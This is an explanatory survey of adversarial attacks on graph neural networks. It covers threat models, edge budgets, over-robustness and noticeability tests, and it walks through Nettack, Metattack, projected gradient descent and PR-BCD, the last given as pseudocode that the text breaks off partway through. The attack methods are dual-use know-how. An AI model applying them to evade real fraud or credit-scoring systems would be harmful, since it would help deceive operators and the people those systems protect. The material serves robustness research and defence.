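# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks and the defences against them

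## How a graph neural network classifies nodes, and how an edge can change the answer

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite each other, customers who send each other money, or atoms joined by bonds. It computes a representation of each item from the item's own data and the data of the items linked to it. Using the links often makes the model more accurate, but it also means that someone who can add or remove links, or open new accounts, may alter the model's output for an item they never touched. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a change of this kind, usually small, chosen to make the model wrong. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a credit model that rates a user partly by the credit of the user's contacts. A criminal could disguise himself with little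 effort by connecting to the right people on a social network.

### Graphs, features and labels

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. The model takes two matrices as input. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. In an undirected graph $A$ is symmetric, so adding an edge changes two entries. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers describing each node. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations, and each row of $X$ typically records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper.

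In node classification, every node belongs to a class, and the model predicts the classes of the nodes whose labels it has not been given. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the classes can be their subject areas. In graph classification, the label belongs to a whole graph, such as a molecule that a chemist wants to sort by function. The model pools the representations of all the graph's nodes into a single vector and classifies that vector. Each molecule is a separate graph, so changing one does not affect the prediction for another. The papers in a citation network all belong to the same graph, so a single new edge can change the predictions for several of them.

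Labels are usually scarce. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per class, which is 140 of the 2,708 papers in their Cora dataset. Training also used the features and citations of all the other papers, including the test papers, but not their labels. Training on a few labelled and many unlabelled examples is called semi-supervised. Their training was also transductive, meaning that the test nodes were part of the training graph. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are added only when the model has to classify them.

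### Message passing and the GCN

Nearly every GNN works by message passing. In each round, a node combines its neighbours' current representations into one summary, then updates its own representation using that summary and its previous representation. After $k$ rounds, a node's representation depends on everything up to $k$ edges away. In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) highlights two properties that distinguish message passing from an ordinary neural network: the order of the neighbours makes no difference, and all nodes share the same update, so one trained model works on graphs of any size.

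The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the standard example, and it is the model most attacks are first tried on. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations of all nodes at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a self-loop at every node, so that a node's own state enters its update along with its neighbours'. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix with the degrees counted in $\tilde A$, $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers by zero. Written for one node $v$, the same rule is

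$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\; h_u^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

where the sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours, and $\tilde d_u$ is the degree of $u$ plus one.

The fraction in front is the degree normalisation. Without it, a node with a thousand neighbours would end up with far larger numbers than a node with two. It also gives neighbours different weights. Suppose $v$ has two neighbours, so $\tilde d_v = 3$. If one of them has no other edges, its weight is $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 3}\approx 0.41$. If the other has 99 edges, its weight is $1/\sqrt{100\cdot 3}\approx 0.06$. The effect of an edge an attacker adds therefore depends on the degree of the node at the other end, as well as on that node's features.

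Kipf and Welling used two layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns each row of scores into class probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the true class a low probability, on the labelled nodes only. With two layers, each prediction depends on the node's two-hop neighbourhood, so an attacker can influence a node's prediction by changing an edge between two other nodes if that edge is close enough.

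### Homophily and the MLP baseline

Mixing a node's data with its neighbours' helps most when the neighbours resemble it. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features or the same label. It is high in citation networks because papers mostly cite others in their own field. *Graph Neural Networks with Feature and Structure Aware Random Walk* (2021) lists homophily scores of 0.79 for the citation network Cora ML and 0.74 for Citeseer, against 0.11 for Texas, a small network of web pages. In a graph with high homophily, neighbours' data usually supports the correct label, so a new edge between two unlike nodes adds misleading data.

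Comparing a graph neural network with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) shows how much the edges improve its accuracy. An MLP is an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own row of $X$ and ignores $A$. In Kipf and Welling's 2016 experiments, the MLP classified 55.1% of the test papers correctly on Cora, while the GCN classified 81.5% correctly. The figures were 46.5% and 70.3% on Citeseer, and 71.4% and 79.0% on Pubmed.

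Changing the edges cannot harm an MLP, so its accuracy is a natural baseline for a GNN under attack. If an attack pushes a GCN on Cora below the MLP's 55.1%, ignoring the graph would give better accuracy. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures robustness to attacks on a whole test set only until accuracy falls to the level of an MLP. This baseline depends on the set-up, though. The MLP in *Graph Neural Networks with Feature and Structure Aware Random Walk* reached 65.4% on Citeseer, almost 19 points above Kipf and Welling's, so a fair comparison needs an MLP trained on the same version and split of the data as the GNN.

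### The datasets that recur

Most experiments on attacks and defences use a few citation networks. Kipf and Welling list 7 classes for Cora, 6 for Citeseer and 3 for Pubmed, with between 500 and 3,703 word features per paper. Cora ML is a different network from Cora. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) uses Cora ML and Citeseer, and keeps only the largest connected component of each, which is the largest part where a path of edges links every node to every other.

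| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 | Kipf and Welling |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2.8 | Kipf and Welling |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.5 | Kipf and Welling |
| Cora ML, largest component | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | Zügner and colleagues |
| Citeseer, largest component | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 | Zügner and colleagues |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.7 | *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) |

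The mean degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, except for ogbn-arxiv, where it is the published value.

These dataset names are easy to confuse. "Citeseer" can mean a graph with 3,327 nodes or one with 2,110, and Zügner and colleagues label their Cora ML results "Cora". Papers also split the data differently. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labels per class and tested on 1,000 nodes, while Mujkanovic and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes, validated on another 10% and tested on the remaining 80%.

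The ogbn-arxiv dataset is about sixty times the size of Cora and comes from the Open Graph Benchmark, a public collection of larger graphs. Its nodes are computer science papers, and its directed edges run from the citing paper to the cited one. *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025) explains that each paper has 128 features, the average of the word embeddings (numerical codes for words) of its title and abstract. The task is to assign each paper to one of 40 subject areas. *A Gaze into the Internal Logic of Graph Neural Networks, with Logic* (2022) reports that papers up to 2017 are used for training, those from 2018 for validation, and those from 2019 onwards for testing. Few robustness studies use graphs even this large. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their main experiments on Cora ML and Citeseer, the two most widely used datasets in the literature, because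 most defences scale too poorly to run on much larger graphs.

### A toy example

A model small enough to work by hand can show how an edge changes a prediction. The model has no weights to train. To classify a node, it takes the mean feature over that node and its neighbours and outputs the sign. If a node $v$ and its two neighbours all have feature +1, the sum is 3, the mean is 1, and the prediction is positive. Only the sum matters, because dividing by a positive number never changes the sign.

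Suppose an attacker wants a negative prediction. Joining $v$ to an existing node with feature −1 lowers the sum by 1, as does deleting the edge to one of its +1 neighbours. Three such changes bring the sum to 0, a tie, and a fourth brings it to −1 and flips the prediction. Because $v$ has only two edges to delete and its own +1 always stays in the sum, at least two of the four changes must be additions.

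An attacker who can create nodes may need only one. Joining a new node with feature −4 to $v$ lowers the sum from 3 to −1. If valid features must lie between −1 and +1, each new node can lower the sum by at most 1, so the attacker needs four.

The attacker needs more edge changes when $v$ has more neighbours. If $v$ has $d$ neighbours, all at +1, the sum is $d+1$ and the attacker needs $d+2$ edge changes, which is 4 for a node with two neighbours and 22 for a node with twenty. Each neighbour of a high-degree node is a smaller part of the average, so adding one −1 neighbour moves the mean from 1 to 0.5 in the first case but only to about 0.91 in the second.

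Real models roughly follow this pattern. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked chosen nodes one at a time, the number of edge changes needed to misclassify a node was usually proportional to its degree. Attacks on the accuracy of the whole test set caused errors about equally often in nodes of all degrees. Zügner and colleagues allowed their attack a node's degree plus two changes, the same as the toy's $d+2$. After the attack, the model still correctly classified 0.3% of the targets with one to five edges and 5% of those with more than a hundred. The high-degree nodes did slightly better, but the attacker was allowed at least twenty times as many changes on some of them.

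The number of edge changes needed to flip a node depends on how much its neighbours agree as well as on its degree, and neighbours seldom all agree as they do in the toy example. A node with twenty neighbours, eleven at +1 and nine at −1, has a sum of 3 if its own feature is +1, so it flips after four changes, just like the node with two neighbours. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, therefore define a node's robustness directly as the smallest number of edge changes that makes the model misclassify it. Both nodes here have robustness 4.

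### Why finding the right edges is hard

In the toy example, the attacker can connect to any −1 node with the same effect. With a trained GCN, the choice matters because candidate nodes differ in their features and degrees. The changes also interact. A new edge at $v$ raises $\tilde d_v$, which shrinks the weight of every neighbour $v$ already has, so the best pair of edges may not include the best single edge.

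Trying every combination of edge changes is not feasible. In the largest component of Cora ML, $v$ could gain or lose an edge to any of 2,809 other nodes, which gives about 2.6 trillion ways to choose four changes for this one target. If the attacker may change edges anywhere in the graph, there are $n(n-1)/2$, or 3.9 million, possible edges and about $10^{25}$ ways to choose four. The attacker's problem is called combinatorial because its solution is a set of yes-or-no choices, and the number of possible sets grows very rapidly with the number of changes.

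With images, attackers avoid the search by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to each pixel would raise the model's error, and then moving every pixel slightly that way. An edge can't change slightly because it is either present or absent, and the gradient at 0 describes the effect of a step much smaller than the jump to 1. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the actual effect of changing entries of $A$ and found that they often matched poorly. Sometimes even the sign was wrong, so a change that should have harmed the model according to the gradient helped it instead.

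### The papers that began the field

The first two papers on the subject appeared in the early summer of 2018, and the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) describes them as concurrent. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann used a greedy method called Nettack to change both edges and features around a chosen node, and showed that the damage persists when the model is retrained on the altered graph. Dai and colleagues changed only edges, but they attacked graph classification as well as node classification, and one of their methods needed only predicted labels from the model. In their node classification experiments, the attacker could delete a single edge within two hops of the target. This lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to about 71%.

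## Choosing what the attacker may change, know and aim for

The two papers from 2018 gave their attackers very different powers, from deleting a single edge to making as many changes as the target has edges, plus two, so their figures aren't comparable. Anyone testing a model therefore has to begin by defining a threat model: what the attacker may change, how much and when, what the attacker knows, and what the attack is meant to achieve.

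### What changes, and when

A topology attack adds or deletes edges between existing nodes, and a feature attack edits rows of $X$. A node injection attack adds new nodes without changing the existing nodes or edges. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), for example, the attacker creates one node, chooses its features and links it to existing nodes, with separate budgets for nodes, edges and features. Most work on defences concerns edge changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues examined seven popular defences and found that only one of the original papers also discussed feature changes, so good results against edge changes may not show how well a defence handles feature changes or injected nodes.

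For edge changes, the threat model defines a set $\Phi(A)$ of graphs that the attacker may produce from the clean graph $A$:

$$\Phi(A)=\Big\{\tilde A \;:\; \|\tilde A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta \;\text{ and }\; \sum_u|\tilde A_{vu}-A_{vu}|\le\Delta_v \text{ for every node } v\Big\}$$

The expression $\|\tilde A-A\|_0$ is the number of entries in which $\tilde A$ and $A$ differ. The global budget $\Delta$ limits the number of changed edges in the whole graph. It is multiplied by 2 because each undirected edge occupies two matrix entries. The local budget $\Delta_v$ limits the changes at node $v$, and many papers leave it out.

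In an evasion attack, the model's parameters $\theta^*$ come from training on the clean graph and stay fixed. The attacker looks for the allowed graph that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} L_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\, y\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A,X),\,y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $y$ holds the true labels, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the penalty that training lowers, and $L_{\text{attack}}$ measures how wrong the predictions are. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the parameters depend on the attacker's choice:

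$$\max_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} L_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*(\tilde A)}(\tilde A, X),\, y\big), \qquad \theta^*(\tilde A) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X),\,y\big)$$

This is a two-level problem, because the attacker has to train a model on a candidate graph to learn exactly how harmful it is. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe two ways to avoid training a model on every candidate. The attacker can find edge changes that fool a model trained on the clean graph, and rely on the damage surviving retraining. Alternatively, the attacker can write training out as a sequence of steps and differentiate through all of them, which shows how each edge affects the final parameters. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, takes the second approach. This approach needs more computing resources, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found that it almost always did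 more harm than the first.

Evasion suits the inductive setting, where new nodes arrive after training, and poisoning suits the transductive setting. Many papers still test evasion on transductive benchmarks, where a model could in principle memorise the clean graph and ignore every later change.

### One node or the whole test set

A global attack has to find one altered graph that causes as many errors as possible over a set of nodes. In a targeted attack, $L_{\text{attack}}$ covers one node, and the tester usually starts again from the clean graph for each target. A targeted attack that succeeds on 90% of nodes therefore doesn't show that an attacker could get 90% of the nodes misclassified at once. With 1,000 targets and five changes each, the experiment uses 5,000 changes, nearly as many as Cora has edges, but each altered graph contains at most five.

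The meaning of "targeted" varies between papers. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) uses it for attacks on a chosen subset of the test nodes, and focuses on these attacks because they are often harder to detect in real systems than attacks on all nodes.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and any defence, and can compute gradients. An attacker with less knowledge may still be able to send queries and receive class scores, which show whether a small change moved the prediction towards the attacker's goal. If the model returns only the label, the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the prediction flips. An attacker who can't query the model has to rely on the graph or on a surrogate model.

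Papers often put a "grey-box" attacker between white-box and black-box, but the term has no settled meaning. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), a grey-box attacker has the training data and labels and can train a surrogate. In *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), the grey-box attacker knows the graph structure that the model uses. The meaning of "black-box" also varies. *JANUS* (2025) describes black-box attackers as usually relying on feedback from queries, while the benchmark paper defines them as lacking the model's parameters and the labels. It is safer to list exactly what the attacker can see than to rely on either term.

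A tester who wants to know how badly a model could fail under attack should start with the white-box case. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on the model's robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter one. A failed attack by an attacker unaware of the defence shows only that the defence stops that kind of change. White-box tests understate actual security, though, because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and data, as Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge.

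Some attacks need no model, and *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes three of them in its experiments. The simplest adds edges between randomly chosen nodes. DICE needs labels, because it adds random edges between nodes of different classes and deletes edges between nodes of the same class. Structack needs only the graph. It links nodes that have low centrality (few of the graph's shortest paths run through them) and little similarity in their connections.

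| Attack | Changes | When | Aim | What the attacker uses | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Edges, features | Evasion or poisoning | Targeted | Weights of the model or a surrogate | Local, often degree + 2 |
| Metattack | Edges, features | Mainly poisoning | Global | Training data and a surrogate | Global |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | Edges | Evasion, or poisoning by transfer | Global or targeted | White-box gradients | Global, or local for one target |
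| LR-BCD | Edges | Evasion | Global | White-box gradients | Global and local |
| Greedy brute force | Edges | Evasion, or poisoning by transfer | Targeted | Class scores for every candidate change | Local |
| Dai and colleagues' label-only method | Edges | Evasion | Targeted | Predicted labels | One edge |
| Single-node injection with queries | One new node | Evasion | Targeted | A limited number of queries | Nodes, edges and features |
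| DICE | Edges | Either | Either | Class labels, no queries | Global or local |
| Structack | Edges | Either | Global | Graph structure, no queries | Global |

The table lists each attack under its most common use, but testers can use many of them in other categories too. For example, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) treats Nettack and Metattack as representative of both poisoning and evasion.

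### Setting the budget

A natural budget for attacking a single node is some fraction of its degree, since nodes with more neighbours usually take more changes to flip. Most papers set the budget for attacking a whole test set as a percentage of the graph's edges. In their main comparison, Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed 5% of edges for evasion, 2.5% of edges for poisoning, and 100% of the node's degree for targeted attacks.

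A small percentage of a graph's edges can be many more edges than one node has. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, warn that 5% of the edges in Cora ML is 798 changes, when the average degree is 5.68. But 798 is 5% of the 15,962 non-zero entries in the adjacency matrix, which counts every edge twice. The largest component of Cora ML, which has exactly the average degree they quote, has 7,981 undirected edges, and 5% of that is 399. The full Cora ML graph doesn't account for 798 either, because it has 8,158 edges by Jo and colleagues' count, and 5% of that is 408. An attacker who can change 798 edges of the largest component has a budget of 10%.

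The warning still holds with the corrected number. A budget of 399 is 70 times the average degree, and most nodes in Cora ML have fewer than three edges. The attacker could delete every edge at about 200 nodes of degree two, or completely rewrite a few neighbourhoods. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues ran a global attack on Cora ML and found that, even at moderate budgets, most of the nodes it successfully attacked had received more changes than they had edges.

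Percentages also depend on the denominator. In their experiments, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues set

$$\Delta=\Big\lfloor \varepsilon \sum_{u\in T} \frac{d_u}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

where $T$ is the set of attacked nodes, $d_u$ is the degree of node $u$ and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage. This formula counts each edge once. The attacked nodes were a test set of 10% of the graph, about 281 nodes in Cora ML. If they have average degree, $\varepsilon=10\%$ allows about 80 changes, whereas 10% of all the edges in the graph would allow about 800. Two papers can both report "10%" with budgets that differ by a factor of ten.

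They also limited the changes at each node to half its degree, or a quarter on ogbn-arxiv, so that an attacker couldn't rewrite whole neighbourhoods. They then built LR-BCD, a global attack that stays within both limits. At $\varepsilon=25\%$ on Cora ML, an ordinary GCN's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 38.0% under a similar attack with only the global limit, and to 48.5% under LR-BCD. The local limit probably explains much of the gap, although the two attacks also select edges differently.

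Any single budget is somewhat arbitrary, so a tester learns more from a curve of accuracy against budget. Greedy attacks reduce the computation needed for this curve because they choose one edge at a time, so a run with a large budget also contains an attack for every smaller one.

### When the changes alter the true class

A changed prediction on an adversarial image counts as an error because a person can see that the image still shows the same object. Nobody can check a large graph by eye. In the toy example of the previous section, adding four −1 neighbours to a node that had two +1 neighbours flips its predicted class, but most of its neighbours are now −1. If a node's class depends partly on its neighbours, the new prediction may be correct.

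Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested this on synthetic graphs, where they knew the rules that produced the classes. They used a contextual stochastic block model, which assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws its features from a normal distribution around that class's mean. It then links each pair of nodes with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which matches the average numbers of same-class and different-class edges in Cora. From these rules they derived the Bayes classifier, which always picks the most likely class given the features, the edges and the known labels. If an edge change alters this classifier's answer for a node, they count the node's true class as changed.

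Here, each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, so one new neighbour from the other class cancels one existing neighbour from the node's own class. The strength of the evidence from a node's features depends on the distance $K$ between the two class means, in standard deviations. At $K=1$, the features provide on average about a third as much evidence as one neighbour, and at $K=5$ they provide almost nine times as much.

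Gosch, Sturm and colleagues generated training graphs of 1,000 nodes, added test nodes one at a time, and joined each test node to several nodes of the other class. The table gives the share of test nodes whose most likely class changed.

| Edges added at the node | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
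| Its degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Its degree + 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row shows the budget that Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack. At $K=1$, the best classifier reaches 68.4% from features alone and 91.7% with edges. At this setting, an attacker who uses the whole budget on edges to the other class changes the true class of nearly every node. The same budget also allows genuine adversarial examples, because a model may misclassify a node after fewer changes, while its true class is still the same.

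The authors therefore compare a model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, here the Bayes classifier. An altered graph is adversarial if $f$ and $g$ agreed on the clean graph, $g$ keeps its answer, and $f$ changes. It is an over-robust example if they agreed on the clean graph, $g$ changes its answer, and $f$ doesn't. Over-robustness means that a model keeps its prediction after the true class has changed. To measure it, the authors use

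$$R^{\text{over}} = 1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

where $R(f)$ is the number of changes a model withstands, divided by the node's degree and averaged over the test nodes, and $R(f,g)$ counts only changes that leave the true class alone. With a budget equal to each node's degree and $K=0.5$, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness when the attacker linked targets to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the figure was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, lowered the 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy on clean data.

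An MLP doesn't use edges, so it looks perfectly robust in a conventional test and has the highest possible over-robustness in this one. A defence that makes a GNN ignore its edges would have the same problem, yet it would get a high conventional robustness score.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to real graphs. The Bayes classifier for Cora ML is unknown, so Gosch, Sturm and colleagues could only look for a similar pattern there. They found that, among nodes with one edge, the median node kept its GCN prediction through more than ten added edges, and they conjectured that the most robust nodes are over-robust. However, they deliberately used a weak attack. Jo and colleagues object that the method only works on synthetic graphs with a known optimal classifier and would be hard to extend to real data. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues accepted the over-robustness argument and used it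 to justify their local budgets.

The disagreement is partly about whether an attacker's edges are evidence about the node. The Bayes classifier treats every edge as a product of the natural process. This assumption seems right for the example in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024), where a Citeseer paper on quantum computing is labelled "Physics" until citations from computer science accumulate and its label changes. It also fits a hijacked social media account, whose new links reveal a real change of owner. It fits badly when a criminal befriends honest people to improve his credit score, because the new contacts don't make him more likely to repay, and a model that ignores those edges is correct.

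The objection affects comparisons between models less than it affects their absolute scores. In the synthetic tests, strong attacks gave the same ranking of models whether robustness was measured conventionally or only up to the point where the true class changes. With weak attacks, the two rankings could differ considerably.

### Tests of whether a change is noticeable

Some papers also require the altered graph to look normal. Zügner and colleagues fit a power law to the node degrees and reject changes that make the new degrees unlikely under the same law. Others use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. They apply it to degrees, clustering coefficients (the share of a node's neighbour pairs that are linked), or the similarity between each node's features and its neighbours'.

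Jo and colleagues showed that an attacker can easily pass all four tests. They used PGD to produce four times as many candidate edges on Cora as the budget allowed, then added the candidates that moved the test statistic least. This lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack by at most 2 percentage points. The tests barely detect small attacks even without this selection. An attacker who chose edges this way had to add more than 10% of the original number, over 500 edges, before any test reached statistical significance.

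A perturbation that passes a degree test may also still change a node's true class. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues give a construction that replaces an edge $i$–$j$ within one class and an edge $u$–$v$ within another with the edges $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$. All four nodes keep their degrees, but both new edges connect different classes. An attacker who repeats this can turn a homophilic graph into one where most neighbours belong to different classes, with exactly the same degree distribution. Homophily tests are harder to satisfy, particularly for injected nodes, but an attacker adding edges can choose nodes of another class whose features resemble the target's.

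As an alternative, Jo and colleagues trained a detector to score individual edges. They trained it on the altered graph, labelling existing edges as genuine and random unlinked pairs as false, and repeatedly dropped the least plausible edges from the training data. The noticeability score is the probability that a genuine edge ranks above an attack edge, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Metattack added edges to Cora at a 10% rate, the detector scored 0.894, compared with 0.840 for feature similarity alone and 0.549 for a model based on degrees.

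Which detector works best depends on the graph. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages with low homophily, feature similarity scored between 0.45 and 0.52 because genuine neighbours don't resemble each other either. Against PGD, the degree model beat the trained detector on both Squirrel and Chameleon, a similar network. A detector can also score well and still raise many false alarms. One that catches 80% of attack edges and wrongly flags 20% of genuine ones would score about 0.88. If 2% of Cora's edges were attacks, it would find about 85 of them and flag more than 1,000 genuine edges.

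### Matching the setting to a real attacker

Node injection is usually the most realistic setting for an outsider where anyone can create an account. It's an evasion attack if the operator keeps using an existing model, and a poisoning attack once the operator retrains on the live graph. The edge budget depends on the platform. A new account may be able to follow thousands of users without asking, but a friendship needs the other person's consent. In a citation network, an author can inject a node by publishing a paper that cites existing ones, but can't remove references from papers already in print.

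Existing links are harder for an attacker to change. Users can add or drop their own links, and someone with stolen accounts can do so for each account they control. This resembles a targeted topology attack in which every changed edge must touch a controlled node. A global attack that can flip any edge assumes much more access, such as an employee's write access to the database. Edge changes are the wrong setting for some systems. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* lets the attacker alter sensor readings but not the graph structure, a setting it describes as more applicable to sensor networks.

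Usually only the operator's staff and customers of a prediction service that returns class scores can see them. A loan applicant normally learns only whether the bank approved the loan, and a spammer learns only that an account has disappeared, perhaps days later. Both cases are closer to the hard-label setting, with few queries and slow answers. If the operator publishes nothing and takes no visible action, the attacker has to rely on a surrogate model, whose quality depends on how much of the graph an outsider can collect.

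## Changing edges within a fixed budget

An attacker with a budget of $\Delta$ edge changes can't try every combination, so every practical attack takes a shortcut. Nettack and Metattack build the altered graph one change at a time. Projected gradient descent treats edges as if they could be partly present, adjusts many possible changes together, and settles on whole edges only at the end. None of these methods guarantees the most harmful graph within the budget. (MiBTack, a related method, has no fixed budget and looks for the fewest changes that flip a node.)

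### Nettack: scoring whole changes on a simpler model

Nettack attacks one node at a time and replaces the GCN with a simpler surrogate. Zügner and colleagues removed the nonlinear function between the two layers, which lets the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$:

$$Z = \hat A^2 X W$$

An edge change alters only $\hat A$, so the attacker computes $XW$ once. For a target $v$ with correct class $c^*$, the score of a candidate change $e$ is

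$$s(e)=\max_{c\neq c^*}\left(\big[\hat A_e^2XW\big]_{v,c}-\big[\hat A_e^2XW\big]_{v,c^*}\right)$$

where $\hat A_e$ is the normalised adjacency matrix after the change. This is the surrogate's margin with the sign reversed, so a positive score means that the surrogate misclassifies $v$. The attacker scores every change that passes the degree test, makes the one with the highest score, and scores the remaining changes again on the altered graph until the budget is gone. For four changes at one Cora ML node, this takes about 11,000 scores instead of the 2.6 trillion combinations in an exhaustive search.

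Each score is exact for the surrogate because it measures the effect of adding or removing a whole edge. The errors come from choosing edges greedily and from the difference between the linear surrogate and the real model.

### Metattack: differentiating through training

Metattack, a global poisoning attack, treats training as $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A,X),y\big)$$

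The adjacency matrix $A$ is used in every training step and again in the final prediction. Differentiating the attack loss through this whole sequence gives the meta-gradient, $G=\nabla_A L_{\text{attack}}(f_{\theta_T}(A,X))$, which estimates how a tiny change to each entry of $A$ would affect the loss after training.

Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, describe the attack as a loop. In each round, the attacker trains a surrogate on the current graph, computes the gradient $G$, and makes the single change with the largest value of $G_{uv}(1-2A_{uv})$. The factor in brackets is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so the attacker adds an edge where the gradient is very positive or deletes one where it is very negative. The attacker doesn't know the test labels, so a surrogate trained on the clean graph supplies predicted labels, called pseudo-labels.

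Retraining after each change lets later choices reflect earlier ones, but it takes a lot of computation. A 5% budget on Cora allows 271 changes, and each needs its own training run. The meta-gradient also has an entry for every pair of nodes, so memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes.

### Projected gradient descent on partial edges

Xu and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) to graphs in 2019. The attacker gives each pair of nodes a number $p_{uv}$ between 0 and 1. During the attack, the model receives an edge of weight $p_{uv}$ if the pair has no edge in the original graph, and $1-p_{uv}$ if it has one. At the end, the attacker uses $p_{uv}$ as the probability of adding the missing edge or removing the existing one.

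Every step moves $p$ in the direction that raises the attack loss, then projects it back into the budget:

$$\Pi_\Delta(p)=\begin{cases}\operatorname{clip}(p) & \text{if } \sum\operatorname{clip}(p)\le\Delta\\ \operatorname{clip}(p-\lambda) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here clip sets negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the amount that makes the sum exactly $\Delta$. A bisection search finds $\lambda$ quickly.

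Suppose the budget is 2 and a gradient step has produced the values 1.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. After clipping to [0, 1], they sum to 2.7, which is over the budget. Subtracting $\lambda=0.25$ from each before clipping gives 1, 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0, which sum to 2.

At the end, the attacker draws random sets of whole changes using these probabilities and rejects any set over budget. In the example, all three remaining changes occur together in about 23% of draws. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) also try the $\Delta$ changes with the highest probabilities, which guarantees at least one valid solution.

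### PR-BCD: searching a random block of pairs

PGD stores a value for every pair of nodes. Geisler and colleagues estimate that attacking Pubmed this way takes around 20 GB of memory, although the graph has fewer than 20,000 nodes. Their alternative, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a random block of $b$ pairs. It keeps the pairs that prove useful and replaces the others.

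```
Input: graph (A, X), labels y, trained model f, attack loss L,
       budget Δ, block size b > Δ, learning rates α_t,
       E epochs, the first E_res of them with resampling

I ← b random pairs of different nodes
p ← a value just above 0 for each pair in I

for t = 1, ..., E:
    loss ← L(f(A ⊕ p, X), y)         # ⊕ adds or removes partial edges
    save (I, p) if this loss is the highest so far
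    p ← p + α_t · gradient of loss with respect to p
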